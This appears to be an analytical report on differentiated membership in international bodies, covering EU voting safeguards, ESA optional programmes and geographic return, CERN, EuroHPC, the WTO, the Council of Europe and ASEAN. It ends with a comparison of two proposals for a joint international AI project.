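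European Western Balkans' *Seven EU countries push back against Franco-German proposal on limiting rights* (2026) reports that Italy, Austria, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Greece, Slovakia and Slovenia replied with a paper rejecting anything that might suggest "second-class" membership. Montenegro is the candidate closest to joining. The Commission also declined to restrict its veto, saying that all members are equal, according to Portal Analitika's *Evropska komisija neće uvoditi ograničenja na pravo veta Crnoj Gori* (2026).

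On 6 October the Commission proposed a penalty instead. A newcomer would start with full votes. The other members could suspend its votes in the Council if it stopped respecting the EU's values during its first 15 years, Reuters' *EU Commission floats safeguards against democratic backsliding by new members* (2026) reported. The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (2026) describes this as a measure for the most serious cases. The enlargement commissioner, Marta Kos, had said in February that new members that kept the rules would "not even notice" such safeguards, according to European Western Balkans' *Safeguards against backsliding* (2026).

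Older members can already lose their votes under Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, but only if all the other governments agree that there has been a serious and persistent breach. No member ever has. Spieker (2026), in *Preparing for a Wider (But More Unequal) Union*, calls the new clause an Article 7 procedure "at a discount", with a wider scope and lower thresholds. He argues that it violates the equality of states and, through them, of citizens. For example, Montenegrins could lose their vote in the Council over an attack on the courts, while Hungarians kept theirs after the same kind of attack.

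Díez Sánchez replies in *Wider Always Meant Unequal* (2026) that enlargement has always created lasting inequalities between older and newer members, and that the Court of Justice has endorsed some of them. That is true of farm payments and the right to work abroad. But *EU Enlargement* (2026), from the Berlin research institute SWP, finds that earlier transitional terms applied almost exclusively to policies, and that no new member has had to accept reduced votes. This matters because a state with a full vote can use it to defend itself against its other disadvantages.

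Zweers (2026) observes in *Challenge accepted?* that current members, rather than newcomers, cause today's blockages. Hungary has obstructed several policies, and Bulgaria and Greece held up North Macedonia's accession for reasons that had little to do with the EU. A rough calculation supports him. If each government independently has a 2 per cent chance of vetoing any given decision, the decision will pass 58 per cent of the time with 27 governments (0.98²⁷), 57 per cent with 28, and 49 per cent with 35. Denying the veto to eight newcomers would prevent that nine-point drop, but the current members would still block 42 per cent of decisions.

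Majority voting would treat current and new members alike. All five governments behind the June paper also signed the September letter in which eleven governments asked to explore it in foreign policy, so they are open to limiting their own vetoes too. Austria also signed the letter, which is consistent with its earlier opposition to special limits for newcomers. But every current member would have to agree to majority voting, while a candidate has much less power to refuse special limits. That is probably why the special limits have advanced further.

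EPC's *Safeguards and post-accession conditionality for Montenegro* suggests, as a compromise, that members limit a newcomer's use of unanimity only in exceptional cases and only in areas that an active safeguard directly affects. In October governments were divided over the 15-year period and the suspension of votes (Euronews' *EU begins talks on tougher safeguards with Montenegro* (2026)), and by mid-November they were considering a shorter period (Euronews' *EU countries weigh shorter probation period for newcomers* (2026)). Candidates would have no say on the safeguards (Euronews' *EU candidates will not have a say on anti-Orbán safeguards* (2026)), but Montenegro can still refuse to sign its accession treaty. Its president, Jakov Milatović, has called membership without voting rights "off the table" (Euronews' *EU voting limits could open Pandora's box, Montenegro president says* (2026)).

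### How voting rules change the wish to stay outside

The earlier example of six insiders and one undecided state can include the value of a vote. Each participant produced a benefit of 2 for every insider, and joining cost 10, so the seventh state gained 4 by joining. If 40 per cent of the benefit leaks out, it gets 4.8 by staying outside. Now suppose that an ordinary vote on the policy is worth 1 to this state, and that a double majority makes an outsider's vote worth 2:

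| Voting rule | Value of joining | Value of staying out | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only participants vote | 5 | 4.8 | Joins |
| Everyone votes | 5 | 5.8 | Stays out |
| Double majority | 5 | 6.8 | Stays out |

The Council's rule therefore makes staying outside less attractive, while the Parliament's makes it slightly easier. The Council's rule gives governments the most reason to join at the start, while the participants are still writing the law. EUR-Lex's *Consolidated Version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* requires the participants to encourage others to join, but a latecomer can vote only on later changes. Governments that care more about sovereignty than influence may not respond to this incentive. Spain had no vote on the patent regulation in the Council and has stayed out anyway.

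A double majority, which requires a majority among both participants and outsiders, discourages outsiders from joining. The effect grows as the outer group shrinks, because each remaining outsider has a larger share of that group's vote, and the last one would give up a veto by joining. That is acceptable if the aim is to protect countries that cannot or will not join, but it makes the double majority a poor rule for an organization that hopes all its members will eventually join.

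A candidate country may find even membership with fewer votes worth accepting, because the alternative is staying out of the EU altogether. SWP reports that the governments of Albania and even Serbia have signalled that they would accept this in return for rapid entry. It sees a warning in Serbia's hope that giving up its veto would earn it easier terms on democracy and the rule of law. Supporters of the safeguards do not want to attract governments that offer their vote in exchange for lower standards.

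## Optional programmes and industrial return at the European Space Agency

Since ten governments signed its convention in May 1975, the European Space Agency (ESA) has given members a vote only on the programmes they take part in. ESA is separate from the EU, and its 23 members include Britain, Norway and Switzerland. All members pay for a common core, but most of the money goes to optional programmes, and each member decides which of these to join and fund. This is à la carte integration with an unusual incentive to join, because much of what a country pays comes back as contracts for its own firms.

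### A small core and a long menu

The convention (ESA, 2010) makes two kinds of activity mandatory: a science programme, including its satellites, and basic work such as education, technology research and studies of future projects. Members pay for these in proportion to their average national income over three years, and none has to pay more than a quarter of the total. They set the level of funding for five years at a time by unanimous vote, so the member that wants to spend least can hold down the science budget for everyone.

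Mandatory activities account for a small share of ESA's budget. In 2018 the science programme took 9.2 per cent of the €5.6 billion budget and basic activities 4.2 per cent, according to an ESA presentation by Mathieu (2019). Earth observation alone, which is mostly optional, took 26 per cent.

An optional programme starts in four steps:

1. A majority of all members accepts it as an ESA activity.
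2. Members that do not want to take part have three months to declare formally that they are not interested. A member that says nothing is in.
3. The participants sign a declaration that sets out the phases, the planned total cost (the "financial envelope"), each country's share and the first binding commitment.
4. They adopt the programme's budget each year by a two-thirds majority.

By default, participants divide the cost according to national income. They can agree unanimously on another scale, and in practice governments choose how much to subscribe. Italy, for example, provides 55 per cent of the money for Moonlight, a programme for communication and navigation around the Moon.

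Each member has one vote, however much it pays, but non-participants cannot vote on questions that concern only an optional programme. Moving a programme to a new phase requires the approval of two thirds of its participants, who must together provide at least two thirds of the contributions. If one of six participants pays 40 per cent, it can block the next phase even if the other five want it. The five may still arrange to continue without it.

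Space projects often cost more than planned, so the convention lets a country leave a programme over rising costs only if they exceed the envelope by more than 20 per cent, excluding price inflation. For a programme with an envelope of €500 million, that means costs above €600 million. A country that leaves must still pay its share of contracts already approved for the current phase, and the participants can agree in advance that it will owe its entire original share. The threshold stops a government from using a modest overrun to threaten withdrawal, which would leave the others with a larger bill, but still lets it leave a project that has become much more expensive than the one it joined.

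### The return coefficient

Under ESA's policy of geographic return, a country's firms should win a share of the contracts that matches the country's share of the contributions. The measure is the return coefficient:

return coefficient = share of contract value ÷ share of contributions

The ideal return coefficient is 1. If a country pays 10 per cent of a €1 billion programme and its firms win 8.5 per cent of the contracts, its coefficient is 0.85. Assuming for simplicity that the whole €1 billion goes into contracts, its firms receive €85 million instead of €100 million.

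ESA can make up the difference elsewhere, because it judges the overall return across programmes and over several years. Suppose the same country also pays 10 per cent of the next €500 million. To bring its cumulative coefficient to 1, its firms need €150 million of the €1.5 billion in contracts, so they must win €65 million of the new work, or 13 per cent.

The agency calculates the coefficients every quarter and formally reviews them every five years. At each review, the Council of member states can revise the guaranteed minimum, but the convention does not allow it to go below 0.8. If a country seems likely to fall below the minimum, the director general must propose a remedy that takes precedence over the normal rules for awarding contracts. The country in the example would need such a remedy if the minimum were 0.9, but not if it were 0.8. European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General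 Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”* puts the return for all members between 0.9 and 0.95 over five years. That can only be the level ESA secures for the countries with the lowest returns, because the average, weighted by contributions, is always 1.

ESA's *Industrial policy and geographical distribution* tells bidders to watch for special requirements in the agency's tenders, particularly on subcontracting. A large company may therefore have to find a supplier in a country that has received less than its share of contracts. Steering contracts towards a country does not help much when it has too few capable firms. To address this shortage, ESA set aside some 0.7 per cent of all its programmes and activities around 2012, "like a tax", to build up industry in Austria, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, according to *ESA Strategic Initiative*.

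The formula also weights contracts by their technological interest, so a country cannot be paid back entirely in routine work. If building work counted at half its value, a €20 million contract to pour concrete would add only €10 million to a country's return.

The coefficient compares a country's share of ESA contracts with its share of contributions. ESA spends part of its income on its own staff and facilities, so even a country with a coefficient of exactly 1 gets back less in contracts than it pays. The coefficient is easy to misread as the return on each euro. Britain's was 0.99 at the end of 2024, with a deficit of €41 million, and the UK Space Agency's *Evaluating the benefits of the UK’s investments in the European Space Agency* (2025) wrongly explained this as €0.99 back for every euro invested.

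### What members subscribed in November 2025

Ministers meet roughly every three years to pledge money to ESA. In Bremen in November 2025 they committed €22.3 billion by ESA's final count (ESA, 2025), up from €16.9 billion in 2022 and slightly more than the €22.25 billion ESA had asked for. ESA typically gets 90 to 93 per cent of what it asks for, its director general, Josef Aschbacher, said in Payload's *ESA Secures Record Funding Levels at 2025 Council of Ministers* (2025).

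Germany raised its contribution from €3.47 billion to just over €5 billion, or 23 per cent of the total. Spain, Poland, Canada (which is not a member), Denmark and Austria also increased theirs significantly. Britain made the largest cut. European Spaceflight's *Exploration and the UK Emerge as the Biggest Losers of CM25* (2025) reported that its contribution fell from €1.88 billion to €1.71 billion and its share from 11.2 to 7.7 per cent, which put Britain in fifth place, behind Spain.

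The total conceals large differences between programmes, as the final tables in ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025) show. The amounts are in millions of euros, at the price levels each programme uses, and some include earlier pledges:

| Programme | Envelope | Subscribed | Largest subscriber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and robotic exploration | 3,773 | 2,976 (79%) | Germany, 885 |
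| Future Earth observation | 1,904 | 1,800 (95%) | Germany, 564 |
| Support for operating the Ariane 6 rocket | 1,024 | 1,021 (100%) | France, 537 |
| Secure connectivity, third element | 550 | 355 (65%) | Spain, 140 |
| Moonlight | 393 | 305 (78%) | Italy, 168 |
| Adaptations of Ariane 6 | 304 | 146 (48%) | Germany, 89 |
| New engine for the Vega rocket | 262 | 161 (61%) | Italy, 139 |
| Earth observation for resilience, first phase | 100 | 167 (167%) | Poland, 55 |

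An undersubscribed programme usually shrinks rather than disappears. After the exploration shortfall, ESA and its members began working out what to cut. One candidate was ZefERO, a plan to reuse an orbiter intended for a joint Mars sample-return mission with NASA, according to SpaceNews' *ESA weighing options to address exploration funding shortfall*. The European rover Rosalind Franklin was safe because ministers had funded it in full. Participants did drop some proposals entirely, such as ASSIGN, a new element of Moonlight.

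A programme is most vulnerable when its main sponsor changes its mind. TRUTHS is a British-led mission to measure the climate from orbit, and the UK Space Agency's evaluation still cited it as a British strength in August 2025. In Bremen, Britain moved €78 million from TRUTHS to other Earth observation programmes, and the Czech Republic and Greece withdrew smaller sums. Luxembourg also moved about €24 million from a debris-removal mission to optical and quantum communication, a field in which its satellite operator SES leads a project.

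This freedom meant that Britain could lose interest in TRUTHS without delaying anyone else's satellites, and Spain could pay for all of a €325 million Earth observation project that no other member wanted to fund. But members fund their national priorities, so a programme that many find useful and none considers its own may be short of funds.

### Whether contracts should follow the flag

Critics argue that geographic return makes European space projects slower and more expensive. Suppose the best supplier of a fuel tank bids €40 million, and a firm in a country that is owed work bids €46 million. If ESA picks the second firm, the programme pays €6 million more, and the second firm may have to build a plant even though the first already has one that is half empty. Such choices, repeated over hundreds of components, leave Europe with duplicated factories and a supply chain that is hard to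 change.

Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, criticized geographic return in his 2024 report for the EU on competitiveness. According to European Spaceflight, he considered the rigid division of contracts a major obstacle to keeping up with the global launch market. Such criticism had grown after delays to Ariane 6, which first flew in July 2024, about four years late. The pandemic and technical problems also contributed to the delay, so it is difficult to say how much of it was due to geographic return.

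Defenders reply that the cheaper programme might never have existed. A country can enjoy much of what a space programme produces, such as weather data or scientific discoveries, without paying for it, and the convention lets every member use ESA-owned inventions free of charge. But ESA can reserve contracts largely for firms from the participating countries, so geographic return gives governments a reason to contribute. In the example of the fuel tank, the extra €6 million is a bargain if it persuades a government to contribute €50 million that it would otherwise have kept.

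Eurospace, the trade association of the European space industry, wants simpler procurement but stresses the need to protect member states' investments, especially those of "emerging" space countries. Its support for industrial return is unsurprising, since its member companies depend on ESA contracts. ESA Director General Josef Aschbacher has said that member states confirmed how important the policy is to them.

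The British cut counts against this defence. The government reduced its contribution even though Britain was getting almost exactly its fair share of contracts and an evaluation commissioned by its own space agency put the direct economic return at £7.49 for every pound. The evaluation's summary also gives a total impact of £7.0 billion for costs of £2.4 billion, a ratio of about three. A fair return may be necessary to keep governments paying, but it does not make them pay more when budgets are tight.

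### The launcher competition

In December 2024 a review team of officials and industry experts recommended keeping geographic return but simplifying it through fewer separate accounts and broader programmes in which ESA could balance the work. For its new European Launcher Challenge, a competition to develop commercial rockets, ESA went further and proposed a method called "fair contribution".

Under the traditional method, governments pledge money first and ESA then distributes the work to match. Under fair contribution, companies choose the best suppliers wherever they are, and governments adjust their payments to the result. If Belgian firms win 8 per cent of the work, Belgium should pay about 8 per cent. But Belgium may refuse, leaving other countries to subsidize its firms. De Selding reported in *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules* that some people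 in the industry doubted governments would agree to adjust their payments this way.

Governments were certainly willing to pay. They subscribed €902 million, about twice what ESA had expected. But they could direct their money to particular rockets, and ESA's tables show where it went:

| Company and rocket | Home country | Subscribed (€ million) | Share from home country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isar Aerospace, Spectrum | Germany | 206 | 86% |
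| Rocket Factory Augsburg, RFA One | Germany | 191 | 95% |
| MaiaSpace, Maia | France | 184 | 97% |
| PLD Space, Miura | Spain | 169 | 99.9% |
| Orbex, Prime | Britain | 35 | 62% |

Another €118 million, nearly all of it British, had not yet been assigned to a rocket. Of the rest, 93 per cent came from the home country of the company it supports. Norway, the main foreign backer of Spectrum, hosts the rocket's spaceport. The companies may be free to choose suppliers anywhere, but governments now choose the firm along with the programme, so contracts for whole rockets still go mostly to firms in the countries that fund them. This supports the defenders' view of why governments pay. It also means that Europe is funding five small rockets, the kind of duplication the critics complain about.

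### CERN and its single core programme

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has almost no optional programmes. Its members pay for one core programme, which includes the Large Hadron Collider, in proportion to national income. A government that does not want the next accelerator cannot refuse to fund it and still take part in the rest of the programme.

CERN's convention allows voluntary extra programmes, and in the 1960s its members planned a large new accelerator as one of them. In 1968 Britain declined to take part. The project went ahead in 1971, with Britain included, after its designers cut the cost by placing the accelerator next to the existing laboratory.

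Industrial return matters less at CERN than at ESA. Hartley, in *Considerations on Holistic View of Return*, puts CERN's annual budget at about 1.2 billion Swiss francs, of which about 500 million goes on purchases. Local suppliers dominate building work, industrial services and utilities, so CERN focuses on how evenly its spending on supplies, which came to 269 million francs in 2023, is spread across countries. It normally takes the cheapest bid that meets the specification. If a firm from a country with a poor return bids close to that price, it can win the contract by matching it, so CERN pays nothing extra to improve that country's return.

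CERN can do this because its members mostly want the same thing from it. Physicists from every member country use the same accelerator, and their governments do not expect it to sustain a national industry. ESA's science programme works in much the same way, with compulsory contributions based on each member's national income. ESA's members differ far more over rockets and communication satellites, where they have companies to protect, so a single compulsory programme for those would probably be small.

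### Paying for computing time at EuroHPC

Countries that contribute to EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, get a different return, in the form of votes. The EU, more than 30 countries and industry associations use EuroHPC to buy and run supercomputers together. The European Commission holds half the votes on its governing board, and the participating countries share the other half. These countries have equal votes on general matters, but their votes on buying and running the machines depend on what they contribute.

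Computing time is also shared in proportion to funding. Suppose a supercomputer costs €200 million over its lifetime. The EU pays €100 million, the host country €50 million and four partner countries €12.5 million each. The EU then controls half the computing time, the host a quarter and each partner 6.25 per cent. LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, works this way, with the EU getting half the capacity and a group of mostly northern European countries sharing the rest according to their contributions.

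Researchers in a country that paid nothing towards a EuroHPC supercomputer can still apply to use the EU's half of its computing time. Being left out is therefore less of a disadvantage than at ESA, where firms from participating countries get priority for contracts. This also weakens the incentive to contribute, though researchers in a country that depends on the EU's half have to compete with applicants from everywhere else. Because computing time is easy to divide, EuroHPC can give a small contributor a share of it without splitting up the construction work.

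In January 2026 the EU extended EuroHPC's mandate to AI gigafactories, planned computing centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. These are too expensive for the supercomputer formula, so private investors are to provide most of the money. The EU may pay up to 17 per cent of the investment in computing infrastructure, and the countries that back a project must at least match the EU's contribution. For a €4 billion centre, the EU could pay €680 million, with the backing countries paying at least as much and investors up to €2.64 billion.

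Countries can therefore join one gigafactory and ignore the others, as with an optional programme at ESA. Several countries may also back one together, with sites in more than one country, which lets smaller states take part. But the matching rule favours governments with money to spend. A country that cannot raise its share may have no gigafactory of its own while helping to pay for those elsewhere through the EU budget.

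## Whether uneven membership fragments or stabilizes organizations

ESA's founders planned for optional programmes, and no member has ever left. Most organizations adopt uneven terms later, after members have quarrelled over a common policy. Critics warn that an organization whose members choose their own commitments will eventually break up.

Signs that an organization is fragmenting include members leaving, setting up rival bodies for the same work, following conflicting rules or ignoring rules they have accepted. Members may also stop paying into a common budget or using a common court. An organization is stable if few of these things happen even when its members disagree.

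An organization can be stable without being useful. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2024) counts an organization as dead only if it has fewer than three members, has held no full meeting for ten years or has dissolved its secretariat. By that standard, an organization that meets every year but decides nothing is still alive, though some scholars call such organizations "zombies".

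### Two arguments and the point where they part

According to the fragmentation argument, each exception leaves members with fewer chances to trade concessions across policies. Separate groups then need their own committees, budgets and perhaps judges, so members have less reason to pay for the common ones. A state that stays out of half the organization's work also gives up less by leaving. Other governments see that exceptions are available and ask for their own.

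The argument that uneven membership stabilizes organizations extends the containment argument about opt-outs to the whole organization. Members will disagree under any rules, but uneven terms let a reluctant state refuse one policy without blocking it or leaving. The others can then pursue that policy through the existing secretariat and court instead of setting up a rival body.

The two sides disagree mainly about what reluctant states would do without exceptions. Exceptions weaken the organization needlessly if those states would eventually accept the common rule, but they preserve an agreement or a member if the states would otherwise veto the rule or leave. The EU's experience cannot settle the question, because Britain is the only member state to have left and its case is consistent with both views.

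### Optional trade codes, a single package and the return of subsets

World trade is the closest thing to an experiment, because governments have tried both methods. In the Tokyo Round of trade talks, which ended in 1979, GATT members could not all agree on rules for subsidies, technical standards, government purchasing and other matters, so a minority, mostly industrialized countries, signed separate agreements known as codes. A country could belong to the GATT without signing any of them.

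The Tokyo Round codes caused some of the fragmentation that critics expect. Only signatories could bring disputes under a code, according to the WTO, so the GATT acquired several dispute procedures for overlapping subjects. Ria Kemper, a consultant writing for the World Bank, warned developing countries that if they did not sign, they would lose both the benefits of the new rules and a part in managing them. But countries did not abandon the GATT, which had grown to 128 members by the end of 1994.

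Governments then replaced most of the codes with uniform rules when they created the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995. Members had to accept nearly all its agreements as a single package. Only four remained optional, and members ended two of those, on beef and dairy products, in 1997. The codes had therefore been a step towards common rules. However, the United States and the European Community had heavily pressured other countries to accept the package by withdrawing from the old GATT, so any country that refused would have lost guaranteed access to their markets. An organization without such powerful members might have kept its codes indefinitely.

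Requiring all members to accept the same rules also had drawbacks. The WTO normally decides by consensus, and in three decades its 166 members have concluded only two new agreements for all members, on customs procedures and fisheries subsidies. From 2017, groups of members began negotiating among themselves again, but any member, including one that would not take part, can block an optional agreement from being added to WTO law. In the EU, by contrast, a qualified majority of governments can usually authorize enhanced cooperation. Bernard Hoekman and Petros Mavroidis pointed out in *WTO 'à la carte' or WTO 'menu du jour'* (2015) that members find it much easier to sign a preferential trade deal outside the WTO. They wanted to make agreements among some members easier and thought the risks to the wider system were manageable.

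The consensus rule blocked two such agreements at the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. One would simplify foreign investors' dealings with officials. By then 129 members supported it, and Türkiye dropped its objection at the conference, leaving India as the only opponent, according to IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes*. India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, argued that adding the agreement to the WTO risked "undermining its foundational principles", Third World Network reported.

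The other agreement sets rules for electronic commerce. Its 67 participants decided to apply it among themselves while still seeking a place for it in WTO law. They wanted the WTO's director-general to hold the ratifications and WTO staff to support the agreement, including in disputes. India and Pakistan challenged this in July, joined by governments that normally favour subset agreements, as Trade β Blog reported in *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). In October the United States told members that the director-general had no authority to take on the role, and the EU disagreed (Trade β Blog, *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'*, 2026). The participants are going ahead without an answer, and Switzerland, for example, is consulting on the agreement until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler, *WTO*, 2026).

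India has since shifted its position slightly. In September it proposed principles for safeguards that would have to come before members accept subset agreements, but Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) found experts divided over whether this was a real concession. By then the investment agreement had 131 supporters, including 94 developing economies, although India presents itself as a defender of such economies. Other opponents are also inconsistent. The group of African, Caribbean and Pacific countries says nothing positive about subset agreements, yet two thirds of its members take part in the investment one, according to Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026).

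Most of the WTO's fragmentation has other causes. Its appeals court has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of judges, using the veto that consensus gives every member. More than fifty members have since agreed on a substitute appeals procedure among themselves, which partly makes up for the loss of the court. Ordinary amendments can also create conflicting rules. In 2023 the neighbours Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire were applying different versions of the WTO's intellectual property agreement because only one had ratified a change (Trade β Blog's *Is it time for WTO members to rethink how ratifications work?* (2023)).

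India and South Africa made a better case against agreements among subsets of members in a joint 2021 paper, arguing that willing groups will take up the subjects that interest them, such as investment and digital trade, and leave farm subsidies and other concerns of poorer countries stalled in talks among the full membership. If those countries can no longer trade their consent on one subject for progress on another, they lose leverage even if no member leaves. But that leverage has not achieved much lately. On 30 November 2026 the director-general told members that no negotiating area had returned to substantive negotiations, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026).

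### The Council of Europe and ASEAN

The Council of Europe combines compulsory commitments with many optional ones. All 46 members must accept the European Convention on Human Rights and the judgments of its court in Strasbourg. Some members can also set up a "partial agreement", an activity that the other members neither join nor pay for. The Committee of Ministers authorizes it by a two-thirds majority, so a single government cannot block it. Some partial agreements also admit countries from outside the organization.

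These agreements have let states join and leave without harming the other members. Seventeen countries founded the anti-corruption group GRECO in 1999, and all 46 Council of Europe members now belong. Britain left the film fund Eurimages in the 1990s but remained in the Council. When governments set up a register of the damage caused by Russia's war in Ukraine in 2023, Hungary, Serbia and Türkiye stayed out but could not block it.

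The Council of Europe's two serious ruptures were over its core obligations. Greece's military government left in 1969, when it faced suspension over torture and other abuses, and Greece returned after the dictatorship fell in 1974. Russia announced its withdrawal in March 2022, a day before the other members expelled it for invading Ukraine. Making more activities optional could not have kept either government in, because the other members would not make human rights or peace optional. However, partial agreements on film funding and drug policy are an easy test of whether uneven membership stabilizes an organization, since few governments would leave over either subject.

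The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) uses a more limited method. Its charter allows an "ASEAN minus X" formula, in which all but a few members carry out an economic commitment, but only if every member agrees to use it. A reluctant member can therefore delay its own participation or block the others. In services, two or more members may also open their markets to each other first, without giving the rest the same access. For tariffs, the six older members were to remove nearly all of theirs by 2010, while the four newer ones had until 2015, with some exceptions until 2018.

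ASEAN has been very stable. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi, in *International Organizations in Turbulent Times*, counted more than 50 exits and 120 threats to leave across 73 regional organizations between 1945 and 2022, but ASEAN had never lost a member. Its flexible formula probably explains little of this stability. ASEAN imposes fewer obligations on its members than the EU does and has no court that can enforce its rules, so a dissatisfied government can usually stay and ignore them.

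The formula also does not cover foreign policy, where members disagree most. In July 2012, for the first time in 45 years, ASEAN's foreign ministers failed to issue a joint statement, because Cambodia, the chair, would not accept a text that mentioned incidents in the South China Sea. No member left ASEAN, but the others could not speak for it without Cambodia's agreement.

### Why troubled organizations have more exceptions

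Members usually turn to uneven terms when they already disagree, as they did in the Tokyo Round. An organization with many exceptions may therefore lose members later because of the original disagreement. Suppose there are 200 organizations, half of them under strain, and that uneven terms reduce the risk of losing a member in both halves:

| | Uneven terms | Uniform terms |
|---|---|---|
| Under strain | 24 of 80 lose a member (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
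| Calm | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 25 of 100 (25%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

In this example, uneven terms help both kinds of organization. In the totals alone, they appear to drive members away, because four fifths of the organizations with uneven terms were already under strain.

The bias can also make optional terms look more stabilizing than they are. Members may offer them mainly where they trust one another and the stakes are low, as with the Council of Europe's film fund. In such cases the organization would have held together anyway. A fair comparison needs organizations under similar strain, some with exceptions and some without, but strain is hard to measure.

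### Withdrawals, flexibility clauses and reservations

States rarely leave international organizations. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, a policy brief by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across 534 organizations. By some calculations, governments carry out only about 10 per cent of their threats to leave. The annual number of withdrawals has not risen in the past 10 to 15 years, according to Good Authority, which has data up to 2026. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave 66 international bodies, but only a handful were formal intergovernmental organizations, of which it belongs to about 90.

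States that leave have often come to want different things from the other members, and many are losing power relative to them. States whose preferences have diverged are also the most likely to seek opt-outs, so the selection problem applies to individual countries as well. The brief recommends temporary flexibility to ease pressure before a government leaves. The advice is plausible, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas did not test it by comparing organizations that offer such flexibility with those that do not.

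Indirect evidence is mixed. If demanding common rules drove states out, organizations with more authority over their members should lose more of them. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no such link, while Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild (2021) do. The fragmentation argument predicts that exits will spread. The brief by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describes such contagion as unusual, although they had earlier named it as one of the main factors behind withdrawals.

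Their 2024 study tested whether withdrawals kill organizations. It covers 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died, and uses a survival model to estimate how a withdrawal changes the risk of death in the following year. The coefficients translate into these risks, where 1 means no change:

| Who withdrew | Estimated risk of death | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any member | 1.6 times | 0.4 to 6 times |
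| A founding member | 5 times | 1.4 to 20 times |

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that withdrawals do not generally raise an organization's risk of death but that founders' withdrawals do. The first conclusion is too strong. Withdrawals are rare and deaths much rarer (0.7 per cent a year), so the estimated range is wide enough to include a sixfold increase in risk. They also found that organizations seem more likely to survive after an economically powerful member leaves. This is probably chance, because there were only 100 such exits, and at the normal rate fewer than one death would have followed in the next year anyway.

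Survival is also a lenient test of stability, because an organization can lose its largest contributor for twenty years and still count as having survived. Withdrawals are often temporary, though. In the 2024 study, 40 per cent of the states that withdrew later rejoined, and in the 2026 brief about half did.

The best evidence that flexibility helps comes from trade. Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt (2008) studied anti-dumping duties, which WTO members may charge on imports sold below their normal price, but only if they have a national anti-dumping law. Kucik and Reinhardt allowed for the possibility that joining the WTO leads countries to adopt such laws, which addresses part of the selection problem. Countries with a law were still more likely to join, promised stricter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice. But this is evidence for flexibility that every member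 can use, since any member may pass an anti-dumping law. Exemptions for named countries may work differently.

Treaty reservations are closer to opt-outs, because a state joins a treaty but excludes or changes the effect of some provisions for itself. Eric Neumayer found in 2007 that liberal democracies attached more reservations to human rights treaties than other countries. A government that expects its own courts to enforce a treaty has more reason to exclude provisions it can't carry out than a dictatorship that can accept the whole treaty and ignore it. The members of a treaty with many reservations may therefore be more committed to it than the members of a treaty with none.

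### What scholars, governments and voters think

Scholars of the EU mostly approve of differentiated integration. Kröger and Loughran, in *The benefits and risks for the EU of ‘differentiated integration’*, surveyed 95 of them, who gave it an average rating of 6.27 on a scale from 0 to 10. They rated its benefits at 6.45 and its risks at 5.07. Among respondents in Eastern Europe, 28.6 per cent had a negative view, compared with 12.1 per cent in Western Europe. The Eastern figure represents only about eight people, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

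Among the opponents of differentiation, 73.3 per cent worried that it would create divisions, while supporters mostly valued it for helping the EU function and integrate further. More evidence about its efficiency may therefore not persuade the opponents.

National governments are less enthusiastic than scholars. Telle, Badulescu and Fernandes (2022), in *Attitudes of national decision-makers towards differentiated integration in the European Union*, had researchers in all 27 member states read government programmes, leaders' speeches and parliamentary debates from 2004 to 2019 and score what governing parties said:

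| Kind of differentiation | Positive | Neutral | Negative or very negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary (multi-speed) | 4 countries | 10 | 12 |
| Permanent (tiers or menus) | 6 | 5 | 13 |

No government was positive about both temporary and permanent differences. Smaller states tended to prefer temporary ones, and larger, older members permanent ones. These are only general leanings, because governments rarely discussed the subject and each score is an average over fifteen years in which cabinets changed.

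Having an opt-out did not make governments more favorable to differentiated integration. Irish ministers and deputies feared "second-class membership", and Ireland's attitude scores were negative for both kinds of differentiated integration. Romania and Bulgaria, which other members were then keeping out of Schengen, had very negative scores for both. Croatia was also outside Schengen and the euro, but its government blamed its own unfinished preparations and viewed multi-speed integration positively. Estonia's attitude improved after it joined the euro and began to see itself as part of the core.

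Vergioglou and Hegewald's study of the EU's image suggests that voters also distinguish between choosing to stay out and being kept out. Resentment does not necessarily lead to exit, though. Romania and Bulgaria kept applying to join Schengen for more than a decade, and neither government tried to leave the EU.

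## Uneven commitment in a joint AI project

A joint AI project would probably have to keep some states out of part of its work, because anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it and may use it to do harm. Two research groups have published designs that do this. *Building CERN for AI* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), is a blueprint for a public European laboratory that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The author calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

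| | CERN for AI | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | EU countries, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea |
| Lower tier | Partial members, which pay less and take part only in less sensitive work | Later members, which buy shares in stages |
| Votes | Full members only | By share: United States 52%, other founders 15% together, later members up to 23% |
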